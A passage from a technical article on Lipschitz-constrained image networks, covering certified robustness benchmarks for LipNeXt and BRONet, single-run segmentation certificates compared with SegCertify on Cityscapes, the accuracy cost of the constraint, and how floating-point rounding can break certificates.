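| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt with artificial images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

SLL's large lead over convex potential layers at 108/255 comes partly from training. Araujo and colleagues trained for larger margins, which lowers ordinary accuracy but improves robustness at larger radii. The extra images matter more than layer design. With them, BRONet reaches 78.3% at 36/255, about five points above the large LipNeXt without them.

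On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 41.2% verified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 57.0% ordinary accuracy. BRONet reaches 37.6% verified accuracy with 86 million parameters, or 40.7% with artificial images. The much larger LipNeXt is therefore only half a point ahead of the best earlier result. The gain is larger at a radius of 1, where another LipNeXt reaches 22.4% and LiResNet 14.2%.

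LipNeXt differs from LiResNet in many ways, so its success does not prove that skip connections are harmful. Brau and colleagues cite a comparison in which residual terms improved the performance of layers with a built-in sensitivity limit. But skip connections mainly keep gradients from vanishing in deep networks, and orthogonal matrices also preserve the length of gradients during backpropagation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LipNeXt with up to 128 blocks on part of ImageNet. At a fixed width, verified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, then stayed almost the same with 128.

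### Segmentation in a single run

Massena and colleagues applied the same idea to segmentation. Their network resembles DeepLabV3, which examines the image with convolutions at several spacings in parallel and combines the results. It merges branches by both addition and concatenation, dividing a sum of N branches by N and a concatenation of N branches by √N to keep L unchanged. U-Nets were also an option, but in tests on photographs of pets, their average overlap between predicted and true regions was 1.9 percentage points lower.

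The certificate for a single pixel has the same form as for a classifier. If M is the gap between the two highest scores at the pixel, the pixel's class cannot change within a radius of R = M/(√2·L).

A better guarantee is possible for the whole image, because the attacker must share one limited change among all pixels. Changing the class of a pixel with radius R requires moving its scores by at least L·R. The scores of different pixels are separate entries of the output, so the squares of these movements add up, and an attack of size ε cannot make their sum exceed (Lε)². The attack can therefore change a set of pixels only if the sum of their R² is at most ε². To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels by R and, starting with the smallest, counts how many it can include before the sum of R² exceeds ε². Pixels that are already wrong count as R = 0.

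For example, if four correct pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.2, and ε = 0.1, each of the first three could change on its own. Changing the first two together uses 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01, the whole budget of ε², so at least two of the four pixels always stay correct. Certifying each pixel separately would guarantee only one.

Massena and colleagues tested this on 1024 × 1024-pixel Cityscapes images. They compared it with SegCertify, the randomised smoothing method, on a network of the same design without the sensitivity limit. The table gives the share of pixels that are both correct and certified.

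| Radius | Method | Runs of the network | Certified pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz limit | 1 | 81.80% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz limit | 1 | 77.34% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

With enough runs, SegCertify certifies more pixels than the Lipschitz method, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. It also takes about 600 times as long, so it was tested on only 100 images. The Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and covers every change within the radius, while the conformal guarantees of Hashemi and colleagues cover random changes.

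A high share of certified pixels can hide poor guarantees for small objects. For the class "person", the overlap between the predicted and true regions is 47.37% on unchanged images. The guaranteed overlap drops to 31.76% at a radius of 0.01 and 3.83% at 0.1. People take up few pixels in a street scene, and the worst-case calculation assumes the attacker can use the entire budget on them.

The results for finding polyps in images from inside the body have the same weakness. At a radius of 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that the network misses at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels. Real attacks may do less damage, because the calculation allows any change of length Lε to the scores, including changes that no image can produce. In tests on the pet photographs, the gap between the certificate and the strongest known attacks grew with the radius.

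### What the limit costs

The limit lowers accuracy even in networks trained for accuracy alone. In Massena and colleagues' tests of such networks, the limited one classified 92.07% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.41% for the unlimited one. The average overlap over all classes fell further, from 64.55% without the limit to 51.80% with it. The limited network's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so the networks in the table above give up more accuracy for larger margins.

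Some of this loss may arise because the layers cannot represent certain functions. Brau and colleagues explain that a chain of ReLU layers with norms of at most 1 cannot compute |x| without flattening its slope somewhere. A convex potential layer can, up to the sign, since x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove that residual ReLU networks with the sensitivity limit can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a bounded set. The skip connection therefore helps these networks represent functions, as well as helping with training. But the proof covers only functions with a single output, and whether it extends to a classifier with ten scores is an open question.

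The certificates also work better for Euclidean changes than for the per-pixel changes used in most verification benchmarks. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to ε can move the image a Euclidean distance of √3072·ε, or about 55ε. A certificate would need a Euclidean radius of 1.74 to cover a per-pixel change of 8/255, which is about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table.

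At smaller radii the two kinds of method are closer. A Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers per-pixel changes of up to 1.95/255, so the largest LipNeXt has a verified accuracy of at least 55.8% for such changes. Melis and colleagues trained for per-pixel changes directly and reached 65.08% at 2/255, though with lower ordinary accuracy.

Finally, the theorems assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their results. Murray found counterexamples to certificates issued by a program that computes the Lipschitz bound exactly and has been formally proved correct. Rounding can turn a tiny change in the input into a jump in the output, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense. An attacker who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's method keeps the limit for exact arithmetic and separately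 bounds how far rounding can move the scores for any input within the radius.
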